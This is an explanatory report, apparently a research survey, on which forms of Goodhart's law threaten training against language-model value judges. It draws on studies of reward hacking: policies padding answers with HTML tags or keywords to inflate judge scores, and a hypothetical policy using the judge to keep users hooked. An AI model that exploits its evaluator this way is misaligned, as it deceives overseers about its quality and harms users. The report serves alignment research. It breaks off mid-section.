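# Which forms of Goodhart's law threaten optimization against a language-model value judge

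## How a language model serves as a value judge, and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school that drills its pupils in test technique raises its scores without teaching them more.

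Goodhart's law matters for artificial intelligence because developers now train AI systems on scores given by other AI systems. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, can rate an answer by human values, such as whether it is honest or could get someone hurt. A model used this way is called a value judge, and the system whose outputs it scores is called the policy. Let V be how good an output really is, U the judge's score, and X the error, so that X = U − V. Training a policy to increase U is worthwhile only to the extent that V also increases. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that it will. The failure can happen in four ways, which have different causes and so may have different remedies. Much of the evidence comes from judges of correctness, helpfulness or compliance with a checklist, so applying it to judges of moral value requires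 an extra inference each time.

### The training loop

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) built something close to a value judge. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model, to follow a "constitution", a written list of five rules. Three concern harm, honesty and not gaming evaluations. They included the other two, a taste for six particular cheeses and a preference for America, because these are easy to measure.

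In each step of their training, the policy writes 16 separate answers to a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, grades each answer separately, given the prompt and the constitution but not the reasoning the policy wrote before answering. It judges whether the answer followed each rule, violated it or fell outside it, and then whether the answer helped the user. The reward is 1 if the judge finds the answer helpful and finds no violation, and 0 otherwise; answers to mathematics and coding problems must also be correct to earn a 1. Training then updates the policy's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely and the rest less likely, and the next step starts from the updated policy. Grading against written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of replacing feedback from human raters with feedback from a model.

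Scores can be finer than 0 or 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. In one version the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the output meets criterion j and 0 if not. Take a rubric with one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important (0.7) and one optional (0.3). An answer that meets the essential and the optional one earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. In another version the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, which did best overall. Against a judge that gave marks from 1 to 10 with no rubric at all, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain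 is the cleaner evidence. The same model, gpt-4o-mini, acted as judge in training and again in the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31% may reflect a policy that had learned that judge's tastes. Tastes do differ: the experiments in *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and varied the judge, and the trained policy changed with it.

Both Khursheed and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues update the policy by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. Its central quantity is the advantage, which sets how hard and in which direction the update pushes on an answer. The advantage is the answer's score minus the average score of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Nothing matters except how an answer compares with its siblings from the same prompt, and for that reason, as the textbook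 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods. Here are four invented answers, scored out of 100:

| Answer | Judge score U | U minus the mean (70) | Advantage (÷ 5) | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | +7 | +1.4 | 62 |
| B | 71 | +1 | +0.2 | 71 |
| C | 69 | −1 | −0.2 | 69 |
| D | 63 | −7 | −1.4 | 63 |

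The judge scores B, C and D correctly but scores A 15 points too high, so the update pushes hardest towards A, the worst of the four answers. If the judge had scored all four 15 points too high, the mean would also have risen by 15 and no advantage would have changed. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt can distort this kind of training.

Because of the division, scores of 70.7, 70.1, 69.9 and 69.3 yield exactly the same four advantages, so when the answers are nearly tied, a quirk worth half a point can affect the update as much as a real difference in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related problem, unstable updates on very easy and very hard prompts, and a variant named Dr. GRPO that drops the division.

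Optimization pressure is how strongly the process favors a high U. One way to measure it is KL divergence, which is how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. The original GRPO subtracts a penalty for this movement. A developer can also apply pressure without training by using best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest U. Training and best-of-n are hard to compare on one scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that training requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise in score.

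### Where a wrong score comes from

Suppose the policy writes personal advice, and the judge scores each reply on how much concern it shows for the user's welfare. A user asks whether she should lend her savings to a friend who is opening a restaurant. A reply's score can be too high for three different reasons.

The judge may be wrong about what is good. It might mistake agreement for kindness and rank an agreeable answer above a better but unwelcome one. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models harder to fool, lists features of legal answers that a judge could mistake for quality, such as reasoning that leads to the outcome the user wants, or disclaimers in place of an answer. Such an error is a failure of value understanding, the ability to judge how good an accurately described output or outcome is.

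The judge may also have the right values but be mistaken about what happened. For example, the reply may claim that the policy checked the loan agreement and found it sound, when the policy checked nothing. Invented sources, which are also on the *HARVE* list, can mislead the judge in the same way. People can be misled too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

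Some feature of the text can also trigger a high score without any mistaken belief behind the verdict. The clearest case comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), in which a small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5, given the correct answer. The judge's scores rose sharply during training, while the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had begun to fill its answers with surplus brackets and HTML tags, and the judge rewarded them. The judge had every fact it needed, and the task raised no question of value. The result shows that this kind of error exists, but it is little evidence of how often a strong judge makes it, because this judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and penalties that constrained the policy prevented the worst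 of the problem.

An exploitable error is a wrongly high score triggered by a feature that the policy can learn to produce. A judge is robust to the degree that its verdicts stay correct on inputs that a person or training process found by searching for its mistakes. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, and accuracy on one sample can be a poor guide to accuracy on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that used a judge's scores to improve its own prompts. The optimizer found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords and wrapped every rationale in a preamble full of them. The system's developers had tuned the judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

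It is not always clear which of the three is at work. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the policy's rate of lying on one set of factual questions fell early in training, then rose almost to its original level during the stage that rewarded following the constitution, which included an honesty rule. The judge may have failed to detect false statements, or the training prompts may rarely have elicited any.

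### The four forms

Garrabrant (2017) sorted Goodhart failures by mechanism in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a short online essay. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) modeled the mechanisms more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and split some of them further.

**Regressional.** Let U = V + X, where X is noise that has nothing to do with quality. A reply about the loan with a very high score probably has a high V, but it probably also caught the judge in a generous moment. Selecting for U selects for both. If V and X are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the expected true value of an output with score u is

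E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Suppose replies have an average true value of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's error averages zero with a standard deviation of 5. The fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true value is then 100/125, or 0.8, and a reply with a score of 80 has an expected true value of 74. If the error's standard deviation doubles to 10, the expected true value drops to 65.

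In both cases a higher score still means a better reply on average. Garrabrant therefore calls this form the most benign of the four, and also the hardest to avoid, because it occurs whenever the measure and the goal differ at all. The best choice is still the highest-scoring option, but its expected value is somewhat lower than its score. The formula also works as a diagnostic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* optimized policies against one reward model (a network fitted to comparisons between outputs) and used another, the gold judge, to stand in for V. The gold score rose and then fell. Well-behaved noise can't produce that fall, so either the noise was not well-behaved or another mechanism was involved.

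The noise in a judge's scores may be badly behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the goal plus an error, and varies only the error's distribution. When the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. When they have a power-law tail that is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A judge that is nearly always about right but in rare cases far too generous would fit this description, and picking its top-scored outputs would select for its mistakes. Whether the noise is benign therefore depends on the tail of the judge's errors, which average accuracy does not reveal.

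**Extremal.** Outputs with a very high U lie where the relation between U and V seen among ordinary outputs no longer holds. Garrabrant illustrates this with a cloud of points whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are correlated, cut off by a large circle around the center. If the horizontal coordinate is U and the vertical is V, the point furthest to the right among a few hundred will tend to have a fairly high V as well. Among an astronomical number of points, the one furthest to the right sits at the right-hand edge of the circle, where V is zero, no better than average. The correlation in the cloud is the same in both cases, but with so many points, the circle's boundary determines which one is furthest to the right.

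Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. One is model insufficiency, in which the judge has learned a simplified version of the true relation. The resulting error is small among ordinary outputs and large elsewhere, as when someone fits a straight line to a gentle curve and then extends it. For example, a warning about a real risk helps in ordinary advice, and the judge has learned that more warnings show more concern. This rule works for responses with up to three warnings. But a policy optimized against the judge writes forty, and the user never finds the one that should have stopped her.

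The other is a change in regime, where the relation differs beyond some threshold a: V = U + x for scores up to a, and V = U + y above it. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it. With advice, the threshold might be a level of trust. The more convincing a caring reply is, the more good it does, until the user is so convinced that she stops asking anybody else. From then on her welfare depends on the policy being right about everything, and training the judge on more ordinary conversations would not have covered that situation. A better-fitted judge could in principle fix model insufficiency, but a judge can fit the whole observed range perfectly and still fail at a change in regime.

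*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the system's behavior changes sharply as it scales up.

**Causal.** U and V can be correlated because V causes U or because they share a common cause. Raising U in a way that bypasses V then doesn't increase V. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. In the advice case, replies that mention the user's circumstances (the friend's previous bankruptcy, her rent) tend to be good because careful reading of her message produces both the details and the sound advice. The judge treats the details as a sign of concern. A policy that learns to add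 details without reading carefully therefore raises U without raising V. Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide such cases by where in the causal chain the action falls.

They also note that causal failure can happen even when no one misunderstands the situation. An engineer may know exactly how wind speed relates to a site's worth for windmills, yet build so many windmills there that they slow the wind and the relation no longer holds.

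The difference between selecting and intervening distinguishes causal failure from the other forms. Garrabrant writes that causal failure disappears if one only samples high-scoring cases and never acts to produce the score. Best-of-n is selection in this sense because it leaves the policy unchanged. Personal details still come from careful reading, so keeping the reply with the most details is a reasonable way to find the careful one. A wrong idea of the causal structure can still do damage under selection, but according to Manheim and Garrabrant that damage is regressional or extremal.

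Training is less clear-cut. A single GRPO step also just ranks replies that the policy has already written. But the update that follows makes whatever the favored replies had in common more likely, without distinguishing the details from the reading that used to produce them. After enough steps, the policy can produce the details without the reading. If that is right, a judge that is safe from causal failure when it picks among outputs can still be exposed to it when it trains the policy that writes them. In 2017, before language models were trained on one another's verdicts, Garrabrant could think of no good AI example of causal failure and thought such errors were easy to avoid.

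**Adversarial** Goodhart requires an agent with its own goal, W, that competes with V for the same resources. If the agent knows that selection depends on U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W. For example, earlier training might have left the advice policy with a goal of keeping people in conversation. If the policy can predict which replies the judge will score highly, then among the many replies about the loan that would score equally well, it would choose one that leaves the user undecided and with a reason to come back tomorrow.

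In Manheim and Garrabrant's formulation, the judge's score is U = V + X, as before, and the agent ranks outputs by W · X, its own goal multiplied by the judge's error. In their example, this ranking has no correlation with W over the full range of outputs, so a survey of the policy's ordinary behavior would not reveal the problem. Among outputs that clear the judge's threshold, where X tends to be high, the correlation turns positive, so the judge's selection helps the agent pursue its goal. An agent can bring this about by aggravating the noise, pushing into extreme regions or interfering causally. Adversarial failure can therefore work through any of the other three forms, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into subtypes accordingly. It differs from them in that the agent has a purpose of its own, whereas the policy that sprinkled in personal details had none beyond what training had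 reinforced.

### Disputes over the labels

An online critique, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that regressional failure is not Goodhart's law. If seven-foot players are on average better than players of six foot three, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it has not collapsed as a measure among the very tall. The critique would reserve the name for failures beyond the error already present in any imperfect measure. This seems correct as a reading of Goodhart's sentence, but there are still practical reasons to keep the category. A developer who reads U as an estimate of how good the policy has become will be too optimistic by a predictable amount, and with heavy-tailed errors the same simple sum does produce a collapse.

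The critique also objects that "adversarial" is too broad, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the other categories are defined statistically. It suggests finer divisions, such as between a reward whose highest point is in the wrong place and one that only slopes the wrong way in some places. Manheim pointed out in reply that the 2018 paper had already conceded that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He added that failures involving several agents are fundamentally single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His reply supports treating the adversarial label as describing who drives the failure, while the other labels describe how the relation between U and V breaks.

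Later papers use the same four terms differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and predicts that the two will look alike in its data, including for best-of-n, although under Garrabrant's definition pure sampling eliminates causal failure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites the 2018 paper but departs further from its definitions. It defines regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, and extremal failure as the point past which more optimization makes the true outcome worse. Its example of regressional failure is a programming agent that is told to "make it fast" and, when pushed hard, writes fast code nobody can maintain. The 2018 scheme would class this as extremal, because a relation that held under normal effort fails beyond it.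 The 2026 paper also classes a model that training has made too agreeable as an adversarial failure. It treats the training signal itself as the adversary, so its definition doesn't require an agent with a rival goal.

The definitions differ enough to change whether a claim is true. The claim that regressional failure makes the true outcome worse as pressure grows is false under Garrabrant's simple model with normal noise, but can easily be true under the definition of Belenky and colleagues. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) drops the four forms and sorts cases by whether the policy exploits surface features, the judge's internal representations, the evaluator or the surrounding environment.

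The rest of this report uses the four labels as they were defined in 2017 and 2018. A failure is regressional when selecting for high U selects for error as well as value, including when the errors are heavy-tailed. It is extremal when the high-scoring outputs lie outside the range where U tracked V, whether or not V has started to fall. It is causal when the policy raises its score through something other than V. It is adversarial only when an agent has a goal other than V and uses the judge to pursue it; a trained habit of pleasing the judge is not enough. Several of these failures can occur in the same training run. "Reward hacking" is the common term for raising the training score without the improvement it was meant to measure, whatever the mechanism.

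## The view that better value understanding leaves too little error to matter

Optimists point out that language models already know a lot about what people value. If a judge's verdicts are nearly right, they argue, U is close to V, and a policy trained to raise U will mostly raise V. They expect the remaining error to shrink as models improve and to be random, too generous to one reply and too harsh on the next, which Garrabrant considered the least harmful kind.

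### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) makes the best-known case for the first step. It discusses researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that building a safe advanced AI would be very hard, partly because human values are complicated. In a story by Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. He also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things he would never have thought to list.

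Barnett separates three achievements. The first is a system that understands human values, though it may be useless as a guide to them because it could lie or stay silent. The second, which is harder, is a function that people can query and that reports how good any given outcome is. He calls this solving the value identification problem. The third is a system that cares about those values. Barnett claims progress only on the second. He argues that GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and that its ability to tell good outcomes from bad was approaching that of an average person. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use the reply as an adequate "human value function", which is close to a description of a value judge. He thinks ordinary human judgment is a high enough standard because MIRI's own examples require only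 judgments that anyone can make, such as that the mother should come out alive.

He based the claim on how GPT-4 behaved in use and offered no measurements. Later models are considerably stronger, so the claim is probably easier to defend now than in 2023. But we can't infer from "usually reasonable" how large the remaining errors are or whether they follow a pattern.

Researchers have measured error rates for judges that check answers against rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of mistakes in automatically computed rewards. In one study, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8% on medical rubrics, with a panel of frontier models as the standard. On science rubrics, it wrongly accepted 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Judging whether an answer meets a written criterion is easier than judging whether it is good, so a judge of moral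 value may well make more errors.

Most replies to Barnett focused on whether an AI would adopt human values rather than how accurately it could predict them. Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting those values into the system's own preferences. Another reply argued that this is harder because failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, while nothing comparable corrects its bad values. A commenter objected that training can penalize bad values just as reliably if the developer makes the reward depend on the AI's values.

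A value judge is one way to implement that commenter's proposal. The judge only has to predict well, so Yudkowsky's distinction isn't an objection to using its scores. The distinction does apply to the policy, which may learn to get high scores from the judge without acquiring the judge's values.

Another critic objected that "call GPT and ask it what's good" is no more of a solution than dialing a random phone number and asking whoever picks up. The optimists have a good answer to this objection. A model can read the entire exchange and grade every one of the many replies that a training run produces, whereas a stranger on the phone lacks the context and can't keep up with the system asking for advice.

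Vojta Kovarik's reply bears most directly on Goodhart's law. He granted that current models care about human preferences in some sense, but asked whether this would survive a large increase in optimization pressure. He would change his mind if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) without extra input or output filters. Kovarik was writing about an AI's own values, but the same question arises for a judge, because good answers to ordinary questions are evidence that it understands values but don't test its robustness the way jailbreaks do.

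### The price of a small error

Barnett doesn't discuss the four forms of Goodhart's law in his post. To conclude from his claim that little can go wrong, we would have to assume that the remaining error is mainly regressional, and then work out how much harm regressional error does.

Measure V in standard deviations from the average output, so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the judge's error X be independent of V and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The formula from the previous section then reduces to

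E[V | U] = U / (1 + s²)

Now apply pressure by best-of-n. The table gives the average judge score and the average true value of the output that each judge picks.

| Judge's error | Best of 100: U | Best of 100: V | Best of 10,000: U | Best of 10,000: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 2.51 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| s = 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 4.31 | 3.45 |
| s = 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

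With s = 1, half of the variance in the scores is error, so the judge is poor. The gap between the selected output's score and its true value grows from about 1.8 at a hundred samples to 2.7 at ten thousand, so a developer who believed the scores would overestimate the output by more and more. The selected output still improves with more samples, and its true value stays at about 71% of what a perfect judge would have found among the same samples. Halving the error to s = 0.5 raises this to 89% and removes about two thirds of the gap.

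Judge error also increases the number of samples needed. To find an output as good as the one a perfect judge finds among 100, the judge with s = 0.5 needs about 240 samples and the judge with s = 1 needs about 3,000. The extra sampling is substantial but feasible for a developer, and it shrinks as judges improve. If all the error were of this kind, better value understanding would leave too little of it to matter.

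Garrabrant recommends two remedies in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The first is to choose a measure more tightly correlated with the goal, which here means a judge with better value understanding. The second is to correct the overestimate by optimizing against one measure and scoring the result with another whose error is independent. If a second judge with s = 1 scored the winner of the best-of-100 contest, its score would average 1.77, matching the winner's true value on average, because the contest did not select for that judge's errors.

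Independent judges are hard to find, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent ones, because they make many of the same mistakes. With s = 1, averaging nine independent judges would reduce the error to 0.33, but averaging nine that are equivalent to two would reduce it only to about 0.71. Having one judge grade the output that another selected would also miss the mistakes they share.

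### Errors that training averages out

So far each output has had one score with a fixed error. But a language model that samples its verdicts may give the loan advice a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next. If the error is redrawn at each scoring, averaging four scores halves it, which turns the judge with s = 1 into the judge with s = 0.5. Training also tends to average out these errors. Each undeserved score pushes the policy in some direction, but since nothing in the replies predicts which ones will get undeserved scores, the pushes tend to cancel out over thousands of updates.

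Other errors repeat whenever the judge scores the same output. If the judge always gives a particular reply an undeserved 9, scoring it again doesn't help, and best-of-n suffers the full loss shown in the table. The effect on training depends on why the judge was wrong. An error specific to one text, which the policy may never write again, has much the same effect as noise that changes with each scoring. If the error is exploitable, the policy learns to trigger it, and the errors no longer cancel.

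For judges that only pass or fail an answer, the effect of random error has a simple formula. Let the false-positive rate be the fraction of bad answers that the judge passes, and the false-negative rate the fraction of good answers that it fails. A bad answer then earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and a good answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate. The difference between them is

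J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad answers and fails 20% of good ones. Bad answers then earn 0.1 on average and good ones 0.8, so the difference, J, is 0.7. GRPO learns only from this difference, so its learning signal, before dividing by the standard deviation, is 0.7 times as strong as with a perfect judge. According to an analysis that Gupta and Joshi summarize, the policy learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, drifts in no particular direction when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. If its errors are random, the weak judge on medical rubrics would have a J of 0.83, well above zero.

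Experiments support this to a surprising degree. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics. They reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, so that the model was rewarded for wrong answers there and J was only 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. Clean rewards raised it to 75.85%, so the model kept about 95% of the gain. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

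A judge's natural errors can be harmless too. Another study in the survey trained a model to program using tests that passed some incorrect programs. These false passes inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and the policy did not learn to exploit them over 800 training steps. This is the kind of regressional error the optimists expect, which overstates the score without damaging the policy.

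One of several reasons for caution about the 72.02% is that it may depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts slow learning at worst. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also trained a Llama 3.1 8B with noisy rewards and found little relation between the amount of noise and the best score reached: 0.658 with clean rewards, 0.678 with 5% noise and 0.643 with 20%. But each noisy setting had a single run, and the paper warns against treating the result as evidence of robustness.

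The damage also depends on which verdicts are wrong. In one study, reversing the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing the rewards for just 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A value judge that grades each answer separately is more likely to make scattered mistakes within a group.

The effect of reversals also depends on the training method. In a study that used a KL penalty, a fixed amount of training and no clipping (a common limit on the size of each update), random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. When rewards are weaker, the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards its starting point just as strongly, so longer training may not close the gap.

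Qwen models may also have seen the test, MATH-500, before. Shown the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from the same family as Lv and colleagues' model, could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.80%. Random rewards improved the same Qwen model by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on calculation problems that the model couldn't have memorized. Only correct rewards reliably improved the model on these problems, while random rewards left it roughly where it had started and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

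Contamination can't fully explain Lv and colleagues' result, however. If any reward would have produced the climb, the run with half the questions reversed should have climbed too. The reward signal seems to have mattered, even if the final percentage overstates its effect.

A more serious limit is that the errors in these experiments were random by design. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested systematic errors by replacing the correct answers in the training data with wrong answers the model itself had produced, so that training rewarded the model for its own mistakes. When all the labels were wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean training on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME, a harder competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. Averaged over five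 tests, the loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong, and the model's reasoning became shorter.

A value judge could easily resemble this second case. The judge and the policy have often learned from much the same text, and a judge that mistakes agreement for kindness will approve an agreeable reply whether the question is about a loan, a divorce or a resignation. This is an inference, since no experiment described here tested it with moral verdicts. Still, the optimists' argument is weak where it moves from "the error is small" to "the error is random", because better value understanding supports the first claim much more than the second.

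### Rare, large errors

The benign result can also fail when no feature of the outputs explains the errors. A judge could be exactly right about 999 outputs in 1,000 and score the remaining one, chosen at random, 10 points too high. Its root-mean-square error, the usual measure, would be 0.32, smaller than that of either imperfect judge in the table. With 100 samples, this judge does well, picking an output with an average true value of 2.27. With 1,000 samples, that average drops to 1.37, because the samples are now likely to include at least one overrated output, and the judge always picks an overrated output if there is one. The judge with s = 1, which is wrong about practically every output, would average 2.29 with the same number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the more accurate judge's average rises only slightly, to about 1.50, because there are now about ten overrated outputs and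 it picks the best of them.

In this example the error can never exceed 10. If larger errors are always possible, and their probability falls slowly enough, the average true value does not recover. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the judge's error X is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has a sufficiently thinner tail, then keeping only outputs with higher and higher scores brings their average V back to the average of all outputs. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, which the common heavy-tailed distributions meet.) A very high score can come from a very high V, a very high X, or moderately high values of both. When the error is heavy-tailed, it nearly always comes from an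 enormous X, and V could be anything.

A KL penalty, like the one in the original GRPO, is meant to limit the damage. Training then maximizes

E[U] − β · KL

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. The hope is that a policy that stays close to its starting point will stay where the judge is reliable. The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that heavy-tailed scores defeat this. For any target, however high, and any KL allowance, however small, some policy stays within the allowance and has an average score above the target.

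The proof constructs such a policy by changing only how often the starting model produces outputs scoring above some threshold t, raising that frequency to c/t. Those outputs score at least t each, so they add at least c to the average. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is roughly the new frequency times the logarithm of its ratio to the old one. The calculation below uses c = 10 and two invented tails for the starting model's scores, a heavy tail where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and a light tail where it is e^(−t).

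| Threshold t | New frequency of scores above t | KL cost, tail 1/t³ | KL cost, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.00 |

Every row raises the average score by about 10 or more. With the heavy tail, the divergence required falls almost to zero, because a score above 1,000 was already a one-in-a-billion event and making it a one-in-a-hundred event takes little divergence. With the thin tail, such scores were so rare that the required divergence never falls. The policy in the bottom row would behave exactly like the starting model in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 and hit the judge's enormous error in the other. If V is thin-tailed, a policy with so little divergence can't have improved it noticeably, so the advice is no better than before even as the score rises without limit.

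This theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of V, but it leaves open whether training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might let V grow too. They worry more about the common practice of holding the divergence at a fixed level. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. Once scores are high and no further divergence is allowed, the best way to raise the score is to make the hacks more extreme and let quality fall.

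The paper points out that bounding the score rules out the catastrophe. The judges in the previous section gave 0 or 1, or a mark from 1 to 10, so none of them can give a score of 100,000. This is a strong point in the optimists' favor, and for such judges the theorem is mainly a reason to keep the bound. The drawback is that a bound can hide how bad an outcome is. In the paper's example, a trading system with clipped rewards gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A value judge has the same problem with very bad outcomes. If a reply leads to a disaster worth −1,000 and the judge misses the problem and gives it an 8, the error is 1,008 even though the score is unremarkable. Training against the judge doesn't favor such replies, since harmless ones score just as well, but it doesn't discourage them either.

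Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the Pythia model's scores were also close to normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for normal text. The chat model was so unlikely to write this string that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02. These tests showed no sign of a catastrophe, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

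The paper measured the tail of the score U and inferred from it that the error X is thin-tailed. The inference fails if X and the true value V are both heavy-tailed but cancel out in U, which the paper treats as unusual. This may not be unusual with a bounded value judge, whose scores are thin-tailed by construction. The distribution of those scores therefore can't show whether the judge occasionally approves something disastrous.

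Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. They build on the finding that selecting for a measure can work against the goal when the error has the thicker tail. They argue that nobody can write V down, so nobody can measure the error's tail or predict where the harm begins. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the error can grow in any of the many respects that the measure leaves out. They call for a limit on optimization itself.

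Their point about measurement is sound, and the two reward models are not counterexamples to it. Their case for assuming harm by default is weaker, because an unknown tail isn't evidence of a thick one, and the results they rely on hold for particular families of distributions. But the optimists' view depends on the tail being thin, and they have no direct measurement of it either.

Thin tails alone don't guarantee that V keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is thin-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, V rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. Yet in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* the gold score rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the error in real reward models depends on V, so that outputs chosen for high error tend to be bad, but they allow that those reward models may have had heavy tails,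 unlike the ones they tested.

They also show that a judge can be right on average at every level of quality and still fail. In their example, V is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The judge scores outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean without error, but its scores for everything in between carry normal noise with a variance of 4. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs whose scores the noise has raised, and the average true value of the selected outputs ends up no higher than 1, however strong the selection. A judge of personal advice might behave this way if it always recognized excellent and terrible replies but scored ordinary ones erratically. It would then pick an ordinary reply as the best of a million about the loan.

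## The view that the judge fails on outputs unlike those it knows

A language-model judge seems likely to be reliable on ordinary replies and erratic on unusual ones, the reverse of the judge at the end of the previous section. Its training text covers ordinary situations much more than strange ones, so its worst errors should fall on outputs unlike anything in that text. Optimization tends to produce such outputs, so people who hold this view think extremal failure is the main danger. A low average error doesn't reassure them, because the average comes from outputs that nobody had optimized.

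### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in the entry *Goodhart's Curse* on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, starts from regressional failure and illustrates it with an auction. If every bid is an honest estimate that is right on average, the winner has probably bid too much.

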